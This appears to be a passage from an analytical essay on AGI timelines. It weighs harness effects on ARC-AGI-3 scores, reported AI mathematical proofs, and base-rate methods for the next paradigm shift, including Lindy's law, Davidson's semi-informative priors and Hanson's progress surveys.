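The harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. It also controls how much of its own history the model can see. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see a list of its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages as well.

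The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between moves and has the model summarise the history when it gets too long. OpenAI already uses both features in its products. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with this harness. With the Standard harness it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and the lowest score came from the "low" setting, not from the setting with no reasoning. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the adapter. Most of the gap between the two headline scores therefore comes from Astra having to reconstruct its earlier thinking when it uses the Standard harness.

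Much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for models released within months of each other. Even with a harness that kept its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games. Astra did far better under similar conditions, although on a different set of games, so the model itself must have improved a lot.

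*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, reports a larger harness effect. It claims that Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%, scored 99.95% with the vendor's own harness. If the claim is right, the model could already get nearly full marks with suitable software around it. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's measurements because the vendor ran the test and reported the result itself.

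ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every developer the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with that harness. Astra's score with the Provider Adapter is more relevant to A1, because A1 is about what developers can achieve with language models, and developers are free to keep a model's reasoning.

On that basis, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the claim that language models cannot learn something new from little experience. ARC Prize, which had thought carefully about what language models lack, expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could solve the games. Instead, Astra, at its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

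The result covers a narrow kind of learning, though. The games are deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI. OpenAI had studied the benchmark closely by July, so Astra may also have benefited from practice on similar games. The result also does not show that Astra can retain what it learned, since the model is the same as before once a game's saved history is gone.

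The evidence against another claimed limit is stronger. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, and suggested that even a millionfold increase in data and compute might not change that. Eight months later, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Zvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

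Zvi's report is second-hand, and a human shares credit for the proof. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, since developers can generate huge numbers of problems and check the answers automatically. A sceptic could reasonably narrow the claim to fields where checking is slow or expensive. But the original claim covered every academic field, and if these reports are right, it was out of date within a year.

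### Whether reasoning models vindicate the sceptics

Reasoning models are the hardest case to judge. Sceptics said in 2022 that making GPT-3 bigger would not be enough, and developers did add a new kind of training. The sceptics have the better record on the narrow question of whether scale alone would produce today's abilities, or at least nobody has shown that it would have.

Their opponents can answer that the new training took two years to arrive and that developers applied it to the language models they already had. The whole field didn't have to change direction. This fits the pattern Astral Codex Ten describes, in which a new paradigm becomes useful when the old method stops turning extra compute into results efficiently, and scaling then continues with the new one. A1 is the claim that refining language models won't be enough, and reasoning training looks like a refinement. A sceptic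 who calls it a new paradigm instead has to accept that a paradigm shift can happen quickly, which weakens the second premise of Argument A.

Marcus said that a language model working with a symbolic memory would count as a paradigm shift, and Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, with entries for objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. In another setup, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

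Marcus could fairly say that symbols turned out to be useful, perhaps essential. But a language model, not an engineer, designed that notation and wrote those programs, which is closer to what supporters of language models expected. Argument A depends less on who deserves the credit than on how hard the step was. OpenAI's improvement with GPT-5.6 Sol came from changing two settings, and if external memory was the missing paradigm, the field got a usable form of it without a long wait.

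Learning that changes the model itself is probably the best remaining candidate for an ability that needs a new approach. Saved reasoning and notes extend what a model can do within a task, and so far they have worked better than many sceptics expected. It is harder to tell whether they are enough for a model to do someone's job from one year to the next, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor a mathematical proof shows whether they are.

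### AGI and transformative effects

Most of these forecasts concern AGI, whereas Argument A concerns transformative AI, and the missing abilities do not matter equally for both. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* says that an AGI must be able to see, and therefore needs better ways to learn from video. A system can prove theorems or write software without either. Karnofsky's longer definition of transformative AI also includes AI that could do all the science behind a single transformative technology. Developing some such technologies might require little vision, though most would require experiments.

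Reliability matters a lot for economic effects, but how much depends on whether someone can check the work. Suppose an AI system gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and one error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the system succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. But if the less reliable system can try five times and a quick test identifies any success, it also succeeds at least once about 90% of the time, without any improvement in the model. Mathematics with Lean and some programming work like this. Negotiating a contract or treating a patient does not, because a failed attempt does damage and nobody can simply start again.

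So language models could transform some kinds of work while remaining unfit for others, and the size of the total effect is uncertain. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It argues that AI is in a certain sense already smart enough, since it can answer quantum physics questions that are harder than most such work. If so, harder exam questions will not show how close AI is to doing those jobs. EconoTimes (2026) similarly points out that Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show whether it meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of such work.

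More intelligence does not always make a model more useful, either. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Zvi judged Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent but worse in many practical respects, and he kept using mainly an older Anthropic model. This is one user's impression, and a later update could easily reverse it.

Transforming the economy could also require more than AGI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so a system could meet it without being able to control a robot. An economy growing by 30% a year would have to build factories, power stations and houses at roughly that pace. This would require either much better robots or very large numbers of people doing physical work under AI direction. The physical skills that AAAI discusses under embodied AI may therefore be unnecessary for AGI in that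 sense but necessary to transform the economy. If those skills need a new paradigm, a language model that speeds up research might help to find it, and A1 would then be true without transformative AI being far away.

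## Estimating the wait for the next paradigm shift

If the sceptics are right that AI needs a new paradigm, Argument A depends on how long the next one is likely to take. Forecasters have tried to estimate that wait from very little information, sometimes only the date of the last shift.

### Lindy's law

Under Lindy's law, a forecaster expects something of unknown lifespan to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used a version of this reasoning that gives exact probabilities. Suppose *a* years have passed since the last shift and T more will pass before the next, so that the whole gap is a + T years. If we are looking at a random moment in the gap, the fraction that has already passed, a/(a + T), is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than t years exactly when that fraction is below a/(a + t), so

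chance of waiting more than t further years = a/(a + t).

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies Lindy's law to the transformer. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than three further years for something equally important is 9/12, or 75%. The chance of a shift within three years is therefore 25%, and the median wait is nine years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance of a shift within about five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a shift this large should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. He adds that people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will take about that long.

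The same formula gives long waits a substantial probability. The next shift as big as the transformer has a 25% chance of being more than 27 years away and a 10% chance of being more than 81 years away, since 9/(9 + 81) is 0.1. For a shift as big as deep learning, there is a 10% chance that the wait is more than 144 years. The probability falls so slowly as the wait gets longer that the average wait is infinite. Alexander mentions the distribution's heavy tail but uses only the short waits, and a sceptic could just as legitimately use the long ones.

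The calculation also assumes that any paradigm shift of the right size would be enough for AGI. Deep learning and the transformer were both very large shifts, but sceptics think neither was enough, so the next one might not be either.

### Shifts at a constant rate

A forecaster who thinks past shifts reveal something about how often they happen can estimate a rate instead. If shifts arrive independently, with an average gap of m years, the expected number in t years is μ = t/m, and

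chance of at least k shifts = 1 − e^−μ × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

On Alexander's list, the transformer came seven years after modern deep learning. A single gap is weak evidence for an average, but using it gives μ = 10/7 for the next ten years. The chance of at least one shift is then 76%, of at least two 42%, and of at least three 17%.

Because we don't know the rate of paradigm shifts, the nine years without one since 2017 are evidence about it. If we knew the rate and it were constant, those years would be irrelevant, because the chance of a shift next year would be the same however long the gap had lasted. Suppose someone starts with even odds between an average gap of 7 years and one of 30. The chance of nine years without a shift is e^(−9/7), or 28%, if the average is 7 years, and e^(−9/30), or 74%, if it is 30. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which raises the probability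 of the 30-year average from 50% to 73%.

Lindy's law assumes much more uncertainty about the rate. Gott's formula follows if the rate is constant but unknown and every possible rate gets equal weight before the quiet period begins. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least k shifts within t years is (t/(a + t))^k, which makes the methods easy to compare.

| Chance of enough shifts within ten years | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
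|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap of 7 years | 76% | 42% | 17% |
| Average gap of 30 years | 28% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Even odds between the two, after nine quiet years | 41% | 15% | 5% |
| Lindy's law, after nine quiet years | 53% | 28% | 15% |

Sceptics' best argument for a long wait is that AI needs several separate shifts. If one shift is enough, only the 30-year gap makes it really unlikely within a decade. If three are needed, every row gives a low chance of getting them in that time. Over 25 years, though, the chance of three shifts rises to 69% with an average gap of 7 years and to 40% under Lindy's law. Sceptics would also have to show that the missing abilities need separate breakthroughs, because a single new approach might supply several at once.

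It is debatable whether the nine years passed without a paradigm shift. If reasoning models count as a shift of the relevant size, only two years have passed since the last one, and the probability of the longer gap rises only to 55%. Alexander also thinks the leading AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still produce better results with more compute. If so, a period without a shift partly reflects how little companies were searching, and it is weaker evidence of how long they would take to find a replacement once they needed one.

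### Counting the missing insights

Researchers at the Median Group built the insights model, the forecast mentioned earlier with a median date beyond the year 3000. It measures progress in insights, which are fundamental advances that make AI more capable without using more resources.

If researchers have made a fraction f of the necessary insights in T years, and the pace stays the same, the remaining time is

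T × (1 − f)/f.

The model's count starts in 1945, 81 years before 2026. If researchers have made 90% of the necessary discoveries, the rest will take 9 years. If they have made half, the rest will take 81 years, and if they have made a tenth, 729 years. The estimate therefore depends much less on the historical data than on f, the fraction of necessary discoveries already made, which nobody can measure.

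If every value of f were equally likely, this calculation would reproduce Gott's formula with a = 81 and give a 23% chance of finishing by 2050. The Median Group's result for 2050 was only 8%, so its guess at f must have given more weight to small fractions. The result can therefore reasonably persuade only people who share that guess.

The model also separates insights from computing power, which is hard to do for the transformer because its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

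### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster can avoid guessing f by ignoring how far AI has come. Davidson (2021) took this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to forecast AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI had not arrived.

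The simplest method for such a person is the rule of succession, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially counts every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials with s successes,

chance that the next trial succeeds = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

By 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This product simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20%. This is Gott's formula again, with a = 65.

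Davidson rejected this result because the rule starts from absurd optimism. In 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The figures also depend on how finely the forecaster divides up time. With one-month trials the ten-year chance is 99%, and with two-year trials it is 83%. His replacement lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures

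chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v).

The number of "virtual successes", v, determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates this with a first-trial chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly set v to 1. The forecaster also has to decide when to start counting trials and what counts as one.

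With v = 1, the chance of no success in t more trials is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n − 1 + t).

Davidson's method is Gott's formula with N − 1 imaginary years of failure added at the start. His central choice, N = 300, gives a 363/379 probability of no AGI in the 16 years after 2020, or a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. By 2026 there were 70 years of failure and ten years left until 2036, so the same inputs give 2.6%.

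To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate.

| Reference class | First-trial chance it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
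| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the most informative class, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then tried to correct for the failed projects missing from the list. The technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 provide a check, because a method that gave each of them a high chance of success would predict an implausible number of transformative inventions each decade. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured first-trial chances between 1/1000 and 1/100, which imply a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

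Those results are based on calendar years. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted growth in research effort instead, and to 15% when he counted growth in training compute. He gave each of the three methods an initial weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. Cold Takes lists his central estimates for later years as 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

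These figures are low, but they offer little support for the claim that decades of failure make AGI unlikely soon. With N = 300, 64 failed years reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that a forecast below about 5% by 2036 would mostly have to come from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson gave a counterintuitive example of how failures affect a forecast in the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing his work. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. That rule predicts early success so strongly that, by 2020, the failures raise the probability of "impossible" above 90% and cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to below 2%. If the first-trial chance is lowered to 1/100, the probability of "impossible"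 rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. The forecast is higher in the second case because the failures are less surprising and so are weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

The method leaves out any observations of what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. Five years later, the omission may well make them too low. Epoch AI says the method is unsuitable if a forecaster knows what fraction of the work is complete, which the Median Group tried to estimate. In its broader review of forecasts, Epoch AI found that models using outside information, like Davidson's, gave later dates than models based on how AI works. Davidson's median falls after 2100, for example, while a model that compares AI training with computation in biology has a median of 2052.

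Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. Their estimates of the chance of AGI were much lower in the early decades, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of his main model's. Under these models, researchers might by then have completed every step but one. Sequential models support a sceptic's case only if the sceptic has independent reasons to think that several steps remain.

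### The choice of reference class

All these methods require choosing which past events to count, and that choice can easily determine the answer. Alexander gets a median wait of nine years when he starts from the transformer and sixteen when he starts from deep learning. Starting from reasoning models would give a median of two years, with a 10% chance of more than 18. Starting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 would give a median of 59 years, with a 10% chance of more than 531.

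Someone who makes Argument A has less choice of start date, because they have to count from a shift as large as the one they say AI needs. They can't choose a date in the 1960s merely because it gives the longest wait.

Davidson's problem is harder, because nobody has built AGI before. Reviewers suggested other classes to him, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold. He tried to include classes that would support both high and low figures, but admitted that different people using his method would get different results. He also conceded in the forum comments that hindsight may have influenced his range. He already knew that AI research had failed to produce AGI, so he may have counted those failures twice, first by choosing a low first-trial chance and then by lowering the forecast.

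A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on LessWrong, a discussion site, called the method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability that it would succeed. Davidson answers that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over time. If a forecaster begins with, say, a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. I think that deals with the arithmetic, but the forecaster still needs a reason to believe the 10% figure.

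### More researchers and harder ideas

The wait could be shorter than the record suggests because the field has grown, or longer because the easy ideas are gone. Alexander argues that fields usually gain researchers as their ideas get harder, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it, so he expects the wait to be shorter than Lindy's law predicts and calls the law "a useful upper bound".

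Davidson made this argument more precise by defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. Each 1% takes more work than the last, so the definition allows for ideas getting harder to find. If research grows by a steady percentage, the number of trials per year stays the same. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, which means about 2.6 times as many trials a year as in a typical field. The 64 failed years then count as about 164 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as about 41, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or 8%. The chance rises by less than a factor of 2.6 because the higher rate also adds to the past failures.

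On this reasoning, a growing research workforce shortens the wait for the next paradigm only if its growth speeds up. Research was already growing during the nine years since the transformer, so Lindy's law needs no correction if research keeps growing by the same percentage. AI systems that do research might speed up growth, but how much they can contribute is a separate question. "Upper bound" is also too strong a description of a rule that gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, and the wait would be longer still if AI needs more than one shift.

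Davidson's highest figures came from defining a trial as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. He had to guess how much the biggest run of 2036 would cost, and averaged the results for $100 million and $100 billion. This gave about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He raised it to 15%, mainly by giving half the weight to a version that starts counting trials around 2000, when a human brain's worth of computation first became affordable. Starting later means counting fewer failures, which raises the estimate.

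Growth in the field may also undermine Gott's assumption that we are looking at a random moment, as a commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out. If the number of people interested in AI forecasts doubles at regular intervals until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks when it will arrive will ask during the last doubling. A typical person asking would then be close to the end of the wait. But this assumes that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives, and people during a boom that later collapsed could have wrongly reached the same conclusion.

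### From invention to AGI

Alexander's 25% is the chance that someone invents a new paradigm, and turning an invention into a powerful system takes time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, which he describes as its first commercial success. He expects the next delay to be shorter because developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and they now have the compute. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain. He also thinks these companies already know of several possible replacements, and would try them out within a few months, after some confusion, if language models stopped improving.

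This is plausible for an approach that runs well on existing chips and improves with scale, as the transformer does. An approach that needed different hardware, or learned mainly by acting in the physical world, would benefit much less. Measuring only up to ChatGPT also favors a short estimate, because ChatGPT was a successful product and not AGI.

In 2025 two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, both of whom doubted that language models would become AGI, argued about how long a new paradigm would take to get from conception to AGI. One of them, who thought AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely, claimed that it would almost certainly take more than seven years, even if someone discovered the paradigm soon. The other, an AI safety researcher, replied with a comparison to 2018, when language models of the modern kind were the subject of a paper or two and the best AI systems could not pass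 a school science test. Seven years later, language models were solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018.

The sceptic answered that the comparison, if anything, supported a longer wait. Seven years had not been enough to turn language models into AGI, and even optimists expected them to need at least two more. By the sceptic's count, backpropagation took 41 years to get from its invention in 1970 to its breakthrough in image recognition. LeCun, who published his own plan for human-level AI in 2022, said two years later that it would take at least a decade and probably much more. The sceptic added that unfashionable ideas attract little funding, so whoever wrote the crucial paper might already have left the field.

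They also disagreed about how useful today's resources would be for a new paradigm. The safety researcher pointed to more compute, better software and many more experts. Another participant objected that much of this was built for the current paradigm, and that a new one would have its own bottlenecks. The safety researcher agreed that only some of it would carry over, but noted that tools from the "big data" boom of the early 2010s had later helped deep learning, though nobody had designed them for it.

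Much of the dispute was about when to start counting. The sceptic counted from the first formulation of an idea. The safety researcher agreed that the wait from that point is usually far more than seven years, but counted from the last obscure paper before an approach becomes too impressive to ignore. Many little-known research programmes have been running for decades, and one of them might already be close to that point. If so, the invention that Alexander is waiting for has already happened, and the remaining wait is only for it to become impressive enough to be noticed.

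Neither the sceptic nor the safety researcher had a base rate. The sceptic admitted that the claim rested on intuition from watching the field, and the safety researcher said that "less than 20%" would have been close enough to agreement that they wouldn't have replied. The language-model example is good evidence that an approach can change enormously in seven years, but it can't show that seven years are enough to reach AGI, because language models had not reached it.

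The lag between a paradigm shift and AGI matters much more for short forecasts than for long ones. If AGI needs one more shift as large as the transformer, and the shift's arrival follows Lindy's law, the chance of AGI within ten years is 53% with no lag. A five-year lag lowers it to 36%, because the shift then has to come within five years, and a seven-year lag lowers it to 25%. With a ten-year lag, AGI can't arrive within the decade unless the new approach already exists. Over 25 years, a seven-year lag lowers the chance only from 74% to 67%.

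## The argument from slow progress

The argument from slow progress estimates the time until transformative AI by dividing the distance left to cover by the speed of progress. Neither has an agreed unit, so the argument's proponents have tried several, starting with researchers' own estimates of how far they had come.

### Hanson's survey

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson described going back to an AI conference. He had worked in the field from 1985 to 1993, mostly on probability. The demonstration that impressed him most was a system that wrote sentences about simple videos. Judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video.

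Hanson guessed that in twenty years his area had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level abilities, without noticeably speeding up. A few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. He then asked other researchers he met at talks and workshops, and kept adding answers until 2017. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone can look back, find an area that did well and call it a field.

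The table shows most of the answers. The third column uses the previous section's formula, T × (1 − f)/f, where T is 20 years and f is the fraction covered.

| Field and year of answer | Covered in 20 years | Time left at constant pace | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 380 years | None |
| Knowledge representation, 2012 | 10% | 180 years | None |
| Natural language processing, 2013 | 20% | 80 years | No answer |
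| Constraint satisfaction, 2013 | Already past human level | None | No answer |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 years | Faster |
| Constraint reasoning, 2015 | 10% | 180 years | Slower |
| Big data analysis, 2015 | 5% | 380 years | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Language, 2016 | 10% | 180 years | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Robotics, 2016 | 5% | 380 years | Faster in the last 5 years |
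| Human-understandable explanation, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 years | No answer |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. But his sample was only about fifteen people, and each was asked to estimate progress as a percentage of the distance to human level, which nobody had measured. The AI researcher Peter Norvig didn't give a percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, which is informative but hard to convert into a percentage.

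The research group AI Impacts extrapolated the answers in the same way. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports a median of 372 years from 2020, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. A larger AI Impacts survey from 2016 asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. The 107 answers that the paper used gave a median of only 36 years, or 2056.

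Experience explains part of this tenfold difference. Hanson only asked people with at least twenty years in their field. The eight people in the 2016 survey with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years gave 24. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans were averaging over slow early years, or that newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen.

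Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that Hanson's answers conflicted with surveys that asked for a date, which put human-level AI thirty or forty years away. She considered one possible explanation, that Hanson's small sample happened to draw on slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress. The 2016 survey makes this more plausible, because its respondents also gave a median date of 2056 when asked directly.

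### What acceleration does to the estimate

Suppose a field covered 10% of the distance to human level in the last twenty years. At a constant pace, the remaining 90% takes 180 years. Now suppose the pace has been doubling every decade and continues to. The field covered 3.3% in the first decade and 6.7% in the second, so it will cover 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3% in the next three. That adds up to 93.3%, slightly more than the remaining 90%, so the field reaches human level in just under thirty years.

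If the pace doubles every D years, including during the T years already observed,

time left = D × log₂(1 + (1 − f)(1 − 2^(−T/D))/f).

| Covered in the last 20 years | Constant pace | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 years | 32 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 49 years | 30 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 68 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 1,980 years | 113 years | 62 years |

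If the pace is constant, lowering the estimate of past progress from 10% to 5% adds two centuries to the forecast. If the pace doubles every decade, the same change adds about ten years. The conclusion that AI is centuries away therefore depends mainly on B3, the premise that the future pace will match the past one.

The surveys give that premise little support. In 2016, 67% of AI Impacts' respondents said progress in their area was speeding up. Among Hanson's respondents, AI Impacts counted four who saw acceleration, three who saw a steady pace and two who saw deceleration. (The summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* still mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table lists four.) All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later, when deep learning was spreading through the field.

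But none of these people said how fast the pace was rising, and a doubling every decade is only an assumption. That rate would also not explain the gap between veterans and newcomers in the 2016 survey. In the example above, a researcher who extrapolated from the last five years would expect to wait 115 years, while one who used all twenty would expect to wait 180. The gap in the survey was much wider, so either the acceleration was sharper or newcomers did overrate recent progress.

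Claire Cardie estimated in 2013 that natural language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At that pace, it would have covered about 30% by 2023 and reached human level in 2093. By 2023, GPT-4 could write essays and pass the bar exam. It is debatable how close that is to human level at everything the field covers, but few people would say the field had covered only another 10% of the distance since 2013.

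### Speed measured in abilities and in revenue

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu forecast AI progress at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they measured the speed of AI progress by counting the major abilities AI had gained. Besiroglu, explaining Erdil's reasoning, listed complex games, then sophisticated language, then perhaps abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. Training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over roughly the same period. By this count, AI gained about one major ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in compute.

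Besiroglu named three abilities that AI might still lack: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as a person does. If only those three remain, they would take nine years at the calendar rate and a billion times more compute at the compute rate. Besiroglu thought compute might have room to grow by only three or four more factors of ten before AI took up a sizeable share of world output, which would be enough for one more ability. Erdil expected AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does to arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

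The count depends on what qualifies as one ability. Someone who lists coding and mathematics separately gets a faster rate, although they may also have to divide the missing abilities more finely. Patel raised a different objection, that autonomy might take little extra compute, because turning a text predictor into a chatbot took only about 1% more and reasoning training had also used a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that reasoning seems to take little compute only because of everything developers had built first. In 2015 they would have needed far more chips, trillions of words of training text and much more efficient models.

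I find this a good reply to anyone who thinks reasoning was easy all along. But a forecast depends on how much more work developers need to do to reach the next ability, and we can't tell from the history of reasoning models whether autonomy needs another decade of groundwork or only another 1%.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, measures speed by revenue instead. His threshold is $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays for work that people can do remotely. Spending on Nvidia's AI chips was about $100 billion in 2024, between seven and eight doublings below that threshold. Erdil calculates that at a constant growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach the threshold in seven or eight years. But he expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

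The forecast depends heavily on whether growth slows, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose seven doublings of revenue remain and the first takes a year. If every doubling takes a year, the total is 7 years. If the growth rate falls by 30% per doubling, each takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and the total is 26 years. If revenue grows by a fixed amount each year, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the total is 127 years. Erdil's median was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full remote-work automation within ten.

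Erdil's precedent for a slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. AI has not followed this pattern so far. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised 700% over the six months to mid-2026. That is a different series from Nvidia's, and internet companies also grew rapidly for a decade before slowing. Erdil's estimate has also changed a lot. The earlier discussion *AI Timelines* gives his median as 40 years for a slightly easier target, the ability to automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

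### Fast progress on a long road

Steve Newman, a software engineer, rejects the premise that progress is slow. His *AI is Racing Forward*, written for Second Thoughts about twenty months after GPT-4, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. His only reason for expecting a long wait is how far AI still has to go.

Newman thinks we underestimate that distance because we test AI on tasks that are easy to test. An exam question comes with all the information needed to answer it and has a right answer, which also makes it easy to train a model on. Managing a classroom or turning round a failing team comes with neither complete information nor a right answer, so until recently nobody considered how an AI would score. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything because nobody has noticed that it has never faced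 an opponent or played with a teammate.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, his earlier essay on Second Thoughts, adds that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers could not learn how self-driving cars would cope with fire crews until the cars could stay in lane and avoid rubbish on the road. Sixteen years after a promising competition in 2007, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but one had just driven into wet concrete. On this view, estimates of how far AI still has to go tend to grow as AI improves.

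One of Newman's readers objected that several of his examples involve a lack of access more than a lack of ability. A model can't help a struggling team if it has never seen the team's messages, but a company could let it read them. If the reader is right, part of the apparent distance could disappear without any research. Newman's argument is also weak as a forecasting tool, because if every success reveals more distance to cover, no amount of progress will ever count as getting close. To be testable, the argument needs examples of achievements that would show that little distance remains.

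### Three reported stalls

Some versions of Argument B claim that progress has stopped or is about to. The best-known is Marcus's 2022 essay in Nautilus. He reported that when GPT-3 was given a story in which someone added a spoonful of grape juice to their cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking it and dying. He cited research in which larger models stopped improving much on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also noted that a symbolic system had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one in the NetHack Challenge, a contest to build AI for a dungeon game. Marcus inferred that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns.

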